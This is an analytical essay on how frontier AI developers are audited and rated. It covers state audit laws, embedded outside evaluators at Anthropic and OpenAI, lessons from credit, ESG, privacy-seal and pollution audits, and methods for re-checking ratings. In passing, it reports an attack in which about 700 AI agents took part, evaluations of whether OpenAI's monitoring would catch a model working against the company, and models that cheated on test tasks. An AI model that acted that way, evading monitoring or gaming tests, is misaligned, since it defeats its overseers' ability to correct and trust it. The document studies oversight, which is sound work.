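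| White House accord | Each company | None specified | No stated duty to publish the audits | Anthropic and OpenAI link their schemes to it |

Only Illinois requires an audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement starts in January 2028 and has the same revenue threshold as California's SB 53. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says the developer must give its auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Within 30 days, the public and the attorney general get a summary and a redacted report, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. But an auditor who hopes to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient even without owning shares, and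 an experiment with pollution auditors in India tested how much difference that makes.

Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to audits "examining model risks and mitigations". DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring something much narrower, an audit of compliance with its section on safety frameworks. On that reading, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer published an adequate framework and did what it promised there, and need not decide whether the promises were good enough.

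A rating like SaferAI's can give Larkfield credit for a firm promise, and an Illinois auditor can find out whether Larkfield kept it. If Larkfield changes "will" to "may", its audit gets easier to pass and its rating falls. A reader would need the rating to notice that change and the audit to know whether Larkfield kept its earlier promise, so the two together would be much more informative than either one. Illinois will be the first state to require such audits.

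The auditing standard is weaker than it sounds. Accountants have detailed rules for financial audits, built up over decades, but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside AI assessment as nascent. Until these improve, two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have met the law. Enforcement is also modest. According to Latham & Watkins, another law firm, only the state's attorney general can act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine could therefore cost a developer no more than an AAL-2 audit.

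California regulated AI auditors before it required any audits. According to a press release from Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, the law sets up a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency for approving "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise to assess AI models. AB 1405 adds a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a stricter one for best practice, according to a California Assembly analysis.

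A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to request an assessment. So if only some developers volunteer, readers may learn more from a missing assessment than from a favourable one. California's rules could still help Illinois, because developers who need an auditor by 2028 could pick one from California's registry.

In the one-page White House accord of September 29, each signatory promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is not legally enforceable. It also doesn't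 establish a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards.

A signatory could fully keep its promise by hiring a friendly firm, defining the audit narrowly and sending the report to its board. The audit would still be of some use if the board took the report seriously. But outsiders could not tell this company from one that had hired a demanding auditor and fixed every problem the auditor found.

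### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on September 12 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The argument for embedding them is that earlier reviews came too late, since outside evaluators often got only the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here because it is now one of the embedded evaluators, but its argument is right about that attack because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

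In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish during their first negotiations. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees now have offices and hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

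The publication terms are better than the ones METR had at OpenAI in August. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR had been moving towards terms like these for a year. In its 2025 review of a risk report for Anthropic, METR asked the company to confirm several assumptions that the argument depended on, but couldn't publish the answers. For its March 2026 review of the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and published its view of whether Anthropic's redactions were justified.

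METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier. A right to withhold reports can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose 30 out of 100 reviews find a serious problem and a company blocks half of those. The public then sees serious problems in 15 of 85 reports, or 18% instead of 30%. There is no public sign that Anthropic has blocked anything, and SecureBio has already published a pilot review. But a favourable report from the lowest tier is weaker evidence than one from METR, because METR's unfavourable reports would also have been published.

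Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The security specialist Jacob Krell replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that big banks get whole teams of examiners. He has a point about numbers, though six people with access to everything relevant can choose where to look. A bigger weakness in the comparison is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

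OpenAI's agreements of November 16 are more limited. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes agreements with four evaluators. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months assessing four claims, including that training gave OpenAI's models no incentive to work against the company and that OpenAI's monitoring would detect a model that did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

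Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of anything awkward that staff reveal. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors assume the worst when a company withholds access without a good reason, and readers should probably do the same when they see several refusals on one subject.

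Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which an Illinois auditor will have to do from 2028. He also quotes three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation and were recently fired by OpenAI. All three see the new terms as a retreat. By his account, OpenAI said it fired them over improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

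### Does an audit only move the trust?

A sceptic could say that confidential audits solve nothing if the public can't check either the company or the auditor. Instead of having to believe Larkfield, the public has to believe an auditor that Larkfield chose, about evidence that nobody else can see.

Defenders of audits reply that it matters whom the public has to trust. Larkfield gains directly from a good report about itself, while an auditor with many clients would put all of its work in doubt if it lied for one of them. A named auditor also signs a statement with a definite scope, and that statement may later turn out to be wrong. If the auditor works to a public standard and is liable for careless work, its statement is worth considerably more than Larkfield's own.

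This reply is right in principle, but the arrangements of 2026 meet only some of its conditions. The evaluators are named, and several have published their scope in detail, but a public standard is mostly missing. METR published the seven questions it investigated at OpenAI, but not how much evidence it needed to answer one, and Illinois refers to standards that the field has yet to develop.

Liability is the weakest part, and to some extent it is backwards, because evaluators face clearer penalties for revealing too much than for missing a serious danger. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the METR staff at Anthropic work under binding agreements. Evaluators who leak a company's secrets can normally expect legal trouble, while an evaluator who overlooks a serious danger risks mainly its reputation. Brundage and colleagues propose an official body,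 modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, that would audit the AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation. No such body exists for AI yet.

METR's OpenAI report was still much more useful than a self-report. OpenAI published its own account of the attack, but anyone who read only that account would have had to take OpenAI's word that it was complete. METR measured how complete its data was, described what it couldn't see, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important without a note. The public didn't need to see confidential transcripts for any of this, but it does have to trust METR's honesty and competence. If OpenAI gave a second team access too, that team could test METR's competence. It could take fifty of the same transcripts, decide independently which agents had joined the attack, and publish how often it agreed with METR.

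## Credit ratings, ESG ratings, website seals and pollution audits: what checking them revealed

Other fields have run second checks of this kind, with mostly embarrassing findings. An investment bank's model produced different results from a credit rating agency's. Three economists compared six raters' scores for the same companies. A researcher tested websites that displayed a privacy seal, and engineers in India measured factory pollution about ten days after the official auditors had.

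### A bug in a triple-A rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. On Moody's scale, Aaa is the top grade, followed by Aa1, Aa2, Aa3, A1 and so on, and each step down is a "notch". In September 2006, Moody's gave an Aaa rating to a new kind of investment, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO). A CPDO took investors' money and sold insurance against defaults by companies in a large index, with leverage that multiplied its gains and losses. For ten years, it aimed to pay two percentage points more than the rate at which banks lend to each other, which was a high return for an Aaa investment.

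Moody's had no model for rating CPDOs, so it built one, and by the end of 2006 it had rated notes from twelve of them. In January 2007, it was rating another CPDO for an American investment bank whose own model gave different results. A Moody's analyst in New York traced the difference to a coding error in Moody's model. The SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, reported that the error had raised the model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for eleven of the twelve CPDOs, whose notes were worth just under $1 billion. For a note rated Aaa, the corrected result would have been between Aa1 and A1.

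In January, a member of Moody's rating committee wrote that they would rather accept lenient assumptions than allow "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". Moody's fixed the code in February but did not change the ratings. In April, the committee voted against downgrading. Its members worried about Moody's reputation, about investors who had relied on the ratings, and about proving a competitor's criticism right. The notes were also performing well, so the committee saw no way to justify a downgrade without announcing the error.

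Moody's finally began to downgrade the notes in January 2008, citing market conditions. The Financial Times revealed the error that May, drawing on internal Moody's documents. Moody's then investigated, admitted that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and dismissed three managers.

The committee's vote broke Moody's written principles for rating committees, which stated that Moody's would not hold back a rating action because of the effect on itself, an issuer or an investor. Under a 2006 law, an agency that wanted to register with the SEC had to file its procedures and methods. Moody's filed these principles in June 2007, two months after the committee had broken them, and the executive who certified the filing didn't know about the vote. Moody's published the principles on its website that autumn. The breach went undetected for more than a year, and the SEC concluded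 that the committee members had believed they could break the rules without being caught.

The published method failed in two separate ways. A description of a model doesn't reveal a mistake in its code, and a rule about how a committee should decide doesn't reveal how it did decide. Someone could have caught the first problem by reading the code or by building a second model, which is more or less what happened. The second required internal emails. Congress addressed it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires agencies to enforce internal controls over their rating procedures and makes their boards responsible for overseeing them. (The SEC brought no fraud case against Moody's, because the committee met in Europe and the SEC wasn't sure that American law applied.)

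These cases suggest that AI raters should publish their calculations as well as describe them. Outsiders can spot the impossible averages in SaferAI's paper only because SaferAI published the inputs. But the Moody's case is only partly comparable. Moody's and the bank were modelling the same kind of investment, so a difference between their results was a reason to look for a mistake. AI raters have no agreed quantity to estimate, so two of them may disagree, as SaferAI and AI Lab Watch do over Meta, without either having made a mistake.

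### The borrower pays for the rating

Credit rating agencies earn most of their money from the companies whose debt they rate, an arrangement known as "issuer-pays". An agency that gives a disappointing rating risks losing the next fee. The borrower can also ask several agencies what rating they would give and hire the one with the most favorable answer. In the long run, as agencies point out, their ratings are worth nothing if investors stop believing them, but an agency collects its fee this year and may not suffer the damage to its reputation for a decade.

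*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that looked for this bias. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. That pattern is fairly good evidence of bias, because a general difference in the agencies' methods wouldn't explain it.

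The CPDO affair is weaker evidence of this conflict than it may seem, because the committee's recorded reasons concerned Moody's reputation and its investors, not fees. An agency paid by investors might have hidden the same bug.

Reforms have mostly left the basic arrangement in place. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge up front, so an agency can keep its fee even if the borrower dislikes the rating, but the borrower still chooses the agency. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former SEC chairmen supported forcing companies to change their financial auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Among AI raters, Gray Swan is the closest parallel, since several of the developers it ranks are its customers.

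### Six ESG raters and the same companies

ESG ratings score companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct, for investors who care about that conduct or think it affects returns. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores of six prominent raters, including MSCI, S&P Global and Moody's ESG business. The average correlation between two raters was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. (MIT Sloan reported an average of 0.61 for an earlier draft with five raters.) Credit ratings from different agencies agree far more closely.

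If scores follow a bell curve, two raters whose scores have a correlation of 0.54 will agree on which of two randomly chosen companies is better only about 68% of the time (1/2 + arcsin(0.54)/π). They would agree 50% of the time by chance.

Berg and his co-authors then worked out where the disagreement came from. They sorted the raters' 709 indicators into common categories and separated three causes:

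| Cause | Example | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One rater counts lobbying and another ignores it | 38% |
| Measurement | Both rate labour practices, but one checks for a written policy and the other counts incidents | 56% |
| Weight | Both measure the same things, but one gives labour practices more importance | 6% |

So if the raters had all adopted the same weights, they would still have disagreed nearly as much. Berg and colleagues also detected a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall view of a company influences how it scores that company on specific categories. For example, an analyst who admires a firm's climate policy may score its treatment of suppliers more generously. Good scores in ten categories may therefore partly reflect one good impression rather than ten separate pieces of evidence.

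In a later article, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores still contain some signal despite the disagreement, especially about stock returns. They opposed making all raters use one standard method, because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies would learn to manipulate. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) expects the disagreement to last because ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome, whereas credit ratings predict default, which can later be observed.

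The European Union regulates what ESG raters disclose but lets them choose their methods. Regulation (EU) 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2, 2026, requires them to publish their methods, models and main assumptions. They must also disclose whether a rating covers the risks to a company, the company's effect on the world, or both. They have to list their data sources, the limits of those data and their potential conflicts of interest, and give the weights of the three ESG factors if they combine them. Subscribers and rated companies get more detail than the public.

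These rules should make differences of scope and weight much easier to see. They will probably help less with differences of measurement, the largest cause of disagreement, because a reader who knows that a rater measures labour practices from news reports still doesn't know which reports it used for a particular company or how it interpreted them.

AI ratings are likely to have the same problem, so a rater that publishes its criteria and weights but not the evidence behind each score omits the information most likely to explain a disagreement. However, the 6% figure for weights doesn't apply to AI ratings. Berg and his co-authors calculated it across hundreds of companies with widely spread scores, whereas AI raters rank about a dozen developers. Some of these, like SaferAI's top two, have scores so close that a modest change in one weight could reverse their order.

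### A privacy seal on the wrong websites

In the early years of online shopping, people had little idea which websites would sell their address or infect their computer. TRUSTe, founded with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, let websites that met its privacy standards display its seal for a fee of up to $7,999 a year. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal, and in 1999 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, endorsed such seals as an alternative to regulation.

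Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School tested whether the seal meant anything. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and recorded how they behaved. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail that arrived there. It also installed the programs that sites offered on isolated virtual computers, then scanned them for spyware. Edelman compared the results for roughly half a million popular sites with the lists of seal holders:

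| | Sites | Failed SiteAdvisor's tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 were untrustworthy, compared with about 23 at the ordinary rate. One of these 924 sites, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a single email address entered there received 485 messages a week.

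A seal should raise a reader's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. In Edelman's data, 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. A well-known shop gains little from a seal, while a dubious site gains a lot and can get one if the certifier doesn't check carefully. Economists call this adverse selection. TRUSTe relied heavily on what sites reported about themselves. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since 2003 required any member to change anything.

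One reason for caution is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. Another is that SiteAdvisor's tests didn't match TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a site to send hundreds of emails a week, so a site could fail the tests and still deserve its seal on TRUSTe's terms. Edelman answers that users take a seal as a general sign of good behaviour, which is surely how most people read it. Shops and other complicated sites also have more ways to fail. When Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the seal was still a bad sign, though a weaker one.

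TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to change something first. Those figures describe the process before certification, while Edelman measured how sites behaved while displaying the seal.

Edelman says the rival seal, BBBOnLine, got better results because it investigated applicants more thoroughly. He may be right, but the evidence is thin. If BBBOnLine's 287 members had failed at the ordinary rate, there would still have been about a 7% chance of three or fewer failures. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, his estimate for the seal is negative, though not statistically significant. BBBOnLine's thoroughness also made it slow, and it stopped accepting new applicants for its privacy seal.

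TRUSTe had promised to recertify each member every year. In a case brought in November 2014, the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe responded, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn, that the missed checks made up less than 10% of all recertifications in that period. But visitors couldn't tell which sites were affected, because the seal looked the same whether or not TRUSTe had done that year's check.

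The complaint also covered TRUSTe's claim to be a non-profit. TRUSTe had once required members to describe it that way, and after it stopped being a non-profit in 2008, it kept recertifying sites that still used the old description. TRUSTe settled, and the FTC (2014) made it give up $200,000, less than $200 for each skipped check. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies sites.

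AI developers will soon be able to volunteer for assessment under California's SB 813. The TRUSTe findings suggest that somebody should later compare the conduct of developers that obtained approval with the conduct of those that didn't. If the approved developers behave no better, the approval is worthless, however strict its rules are. This comparison would be harder to make for AI than for websites. SiteAdvisor could count junk mail within a week, on hundreds of thousands of sites, but nobody has yet observed the worst harms from frontier AI. Even if some of those harms occurred, a dozen developers would be too few for a convincing comparison.

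### Ten days after the auditor left

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure their air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

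Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left about half the plants under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges visited a random 20% of the plants unannounced and repeated the auditor's measurements, typically ten days later.
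- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also ordered rechecks at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there. They could then compare each auditor's reading with a second one from the same chimney or drainpipe.

The old system turned out to be mostly fiction. For soot and dust, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the rechecks found 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously in a narrow band just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

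| | Auditors' readings in the band | Rechecks in the band |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some cheating continued, as the 39% in the table shows.

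In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the new one. So the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished offenders, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to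 fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity or water in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over the limit.

The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on false reports. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the readings are real, because those plants had bad records. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they also can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the other changes probably depended on each other. Auditors could have taken the higher fee without reporting more accurately if there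 were no rechecks, and even with rechecks, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in clients without random assignment.

Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015, using software to assign auditors so that neither they nor officials can influence the choice. India's national government issued its own rules in August 2025, which also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the national rules for gaps in transparency that could undermine the auditors' credibility.

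These findings suggest that rules about an AI auditor's qualifications and financial interests aren't enough if the developer still picks and pays the auditor, as it will in Illinois. A state could instead assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a fund that all the large developers contribute to, and have a second team repeat some of the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they would at an AI company.

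The rechecks would be the hardest part to apply to AI. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same chimney with a standard instrument, and if the auditor had reported 140 and the engineer found 300, the auditor had to explain the difference. AI has no standard instrument for measuring the risk that a model will help someone make a pathogen. Two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about the same developer, so a bonus for matching the second auditor might mostly encourage the first to guess what the second would report.

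## How to review a rating: documents, statistics and re-scoring

An outsider can repeat much of a rater's work if the rater has published enough of it, even without a standard instrument for AI risk. The table compares the main ratings and reviews of AI companies and models discussed so far.

| | What it rates | What it publishes | What it withholds | Conflicts of interest | Strongest claim it supports |
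|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Twelve safety frameworks | Criteria, weights, quotations, every score and its reason | Each reviewer's separate marks | Helped write G42's framework | On SaferAI's criteria, Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks beat the other ten |
| AI Safety Index | Nine companies' safety practices | Evidence, survey answers, average grades | Individual grades | Two indicators concern its own survey and campaign, and a board member invested in Anthropic | The panel graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in that order |
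| The Midas Project | Single alleged breaches of law | The rule, the evidence, the conclusion | Which releases it checked and cleared | Campaigns against OpenAI | SpaceXAI published no transparency report when it released Grok 4.5 |
| OpenAI Report Card | OpenAI's duties since its restructuring | Facts, links, grades | Its issuer's name and any rule for turning facts into grades | The likely issuer had campaigned over the restructuring | OpenAI appointed the required director in time |
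| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Models' behaviour in tests | Topics and failure rates | Launch coverage has no run counts, transcripts or settings | Sells tests to companies it ranks | Two models cheated far more often than the best ones on Gray Swan's tasks |
| White House framework | Models before release | The executive order | Criteria, tests, results, participants | One official sets the threshold and applies it | A review exists, and OpenAI says it took part |
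| METR at OpenAI | One incident | Questions, terms, findings, limits | Most transcripts and some context | Free model use from OpenAI, which also commented on the draft | About 700 agents joined the attack, judging by the data OpenAI supplied |

The claims in the last column are much narrower than the headlines. The eight steps below are a way to find out whether a rating supports even its narrow claim, starting with the checks that take the least work.

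### Steps 1 to 3: the claim, the criteria and the evidence

Step 1 is to state the rating's claim in one sentence that could be proved false. "Anthropic is the safest AI company" is too vague, but "On SaferAI's criteria, Anthropic's framework of May 2025 scores higher than Meta's" is specific enough. If the rater can't supply such a sentence, or if the rating's headline claims more than the sentence does, that counts against the rating.

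AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman launched as an unfunded one-man project, has trouble at this step. Announcing a new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site had so many numbers in that case. Stein-Perlman answered that they convey a lot of real information and that he knew of no better design. One of the site's designers added that they help people find the interesting parts. That is a good use for a number, but most readers will take a percentage to mean something else. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and nobody in the thread answered.

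In step 2, the reviewer checks the criteria against the claim. The reviewer strikes out every criterion unrelated to the claim, adds up the weight of the rest, and looks for anything the claim needs that the criteria leave out. Both a large share of weight on unrelated criteria and the omission of something central to the claim count against the rating.

To find gaps, it helps to have a second list of criteria from somebody who wasn't rating the same companies. The 2024 rubric by Alaga and colleagues is a good one for safety frameworks. It has seven criteria, which they spell out in 21 indicators:

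| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment |
| Can outsiders tell? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

Under credibility, for instance, graders ask whether there is a clear causal path from the framework's measures to lower risk, whether evidence supports it, and whether experts believe it. Under empowerment, they ask whether the staff who carry out the framework have the resources they need and are protected from, for example, the product team.

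Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that scores high on SaferAI's 65 criteria to also do well on broader rubrics like this one. Nobody seems to have tested that, and it might not hold for feasibility. Alaga and colleagues would mark a framework down if its promises were too ambitious for the company's staff, budget or science, while SaferAI gives its best scores to firm and detailed promises. A small developer that copied the best provision from each of its rivals would easily top SaferAI's ranking, but it might fail on feasibility because it couldn't carry out all of those provisions.

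In step 3, the checker traces a sample of scores to the evidence. For each score, the checker finds the document, confirms that it's the right version, and sees whether the passage supports the score. If 5% of SaferAI's 780 published scores depended on a bad quotation, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The checker should add any score that decides a close ranking, since a random sample will probably miss it.

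A score is easier to check against a company's documents when the rating quotes them. The *xAI Transparency Report*, part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reproduces long passages of xAI's own documents. In one, xAI says it may use what people type into Grok to develop and improve its service. A reader who doubts a score on user data can start from that passage instead of searching xAI's website.

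A few scattered mistakes are normal in a large rating. Missing evidence is much worse, and so are mistakes that mostly favour one company.

### Step 4: fresh reviewers and how well they agree

Next, new reviewers score the same evidence without seeing the original scores or each other's. Ideally they also wouldn't know which company they were scoring, but that's hard to arrange because anyone who knows the field will recognise Anthropic's framework, even with the name blacked out.

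Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, is a common way to measure their agreement. It compares how far reviewers differ on the same item with how far they would differ if somebody had shuffled all their scores:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

For scores in per cent, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two reviewers' scores on the same item. *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores from the whole pool. Suppose two reviewers score Larkfield, the invented developer, on five criteria:

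| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | 50 | 25 | 625 |
| Risk tolerance | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Security | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Pausing | 25 | 50 | 625 |
| Whistleblowing | 50 | 50 | 0 |

*D*ₒ is 1,250/5, or 250. The ten scores form 45 possible pairs, and their squared differences average about 1,124, so alpha is 1 − 250/1,124, or 0.78. Perfect agreement would give 1, and shuffled scores would give about 0. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, scores with an alpha of at least 0.80 are reliable enough to use, and an alpha from 0.667 to 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions.

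Five items are far too few for a real check. If reviewer B had given Larkfield 25 for pausing, alpha would have been 0.89. At least a few dozen items, spread over several companies and all the dimensions, would give a much more stable alpha.

Alpha is more complicated than counting how often two reviewers give the same score, but counting can be very misleading when most scores are the same. SaferAI's scores for the search for unknown risks, for example, are nearly all 0%. Suppose reviewer A gives 10% to one of twelve developers and 0% to the rest, and reviewer B does the same but picks a different developer. They agree on ten of the twelve developers, but alpha is −0.05 because they disagree about the only two that either of them scored above 0%.

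An ordinary correlation would miss another problem, which is that one reviewer may be consistently more generous than another. If reviewer B always scores ten points higher than reviewer A, their scores correlate perfectly. Alpha rightly counts the ten points as disagreement, because if each reviewer scored different criteria, B's generosity would raise the totals.

An alpha below 0.667 counts against the rating. A higher alpha can still leave the order of two closely rated companies in doubt, because the remaining disagreements might all concern them.

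Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply their rubric, which differ in what they show about agreement between graders. In a survey, independent experts, preferably more than twenty, grade each framework separately, and the organisers can report the average and spread of their grades. In a Delphi study, the experts grade alone, see anonymous summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and may then change their grades. Alpha should be calculated from the grades they gave before the workshop. An audit gives the graders confidential documents and access to staff, which helps most with criteria such as feasibility and compliance, but it costs more and needs the company's cooperation.

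The AI Safety Index most resembles the survey, but it has seven reviewers instead of twenty and gives no figure for the spread of their grades. The Future of Life Institute already has the individual grades, so it could publish alpha for each domain. A new panel could also grade the published evidence sheets from scratch. That would test the reviewers but not the sheets, because both panels would miss anything the institute's staff had left out.

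### Step 5: other weights

Step 5 is to recompute the rating with other reasonable weights. If the order changes, as it does for SaferAI's top two when governance counts for less than about 19%, the rater should stop claiming that order.

Alaga and colleagues avoid part of this problem by recommending against a single overall grade. They point out that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else wouldn't deserve praise. If an A counts as 5 and an F as 0 on their six-tier scale, this framework's five As and two Fs average 25/7, or about 3.6, which is between a B and a C. That would be a passing grade in school, even though the framework gives no reason to think it keeps people safe.

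For graders who want a total anyway, they suggest in a footnote multiplying the three categories, each with its own weight:

(*w*₁ × Effectiveness) × (*w*₂ × Adherence) × (*w*₃ × Assurance)

Multiplying is a good idea because a zero for effectiveness makes the total zero. But the weights in this formula don't affect the ranking, since doubling *w*₁ doubles every framework's total. To affect it, they would have to be exponents, as in Effectiveness² × Adherence × Assurance. A reviewer can find this kind of mistake in a few minutes at step 5, but only because the formula is public.

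### Step 6: letting companies contest the facts

The rater then shows each company its scores and the evidence, and asks it to point out any errors. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has done this since its first edition, so it is the best example of how company replies can correct or confuse a rating.

| Edition | Developers | Average score out of 100 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Stanford's team scored public information, and companies could contest the scores |
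| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted their own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 41 | The team revised the indicators and added new companies |

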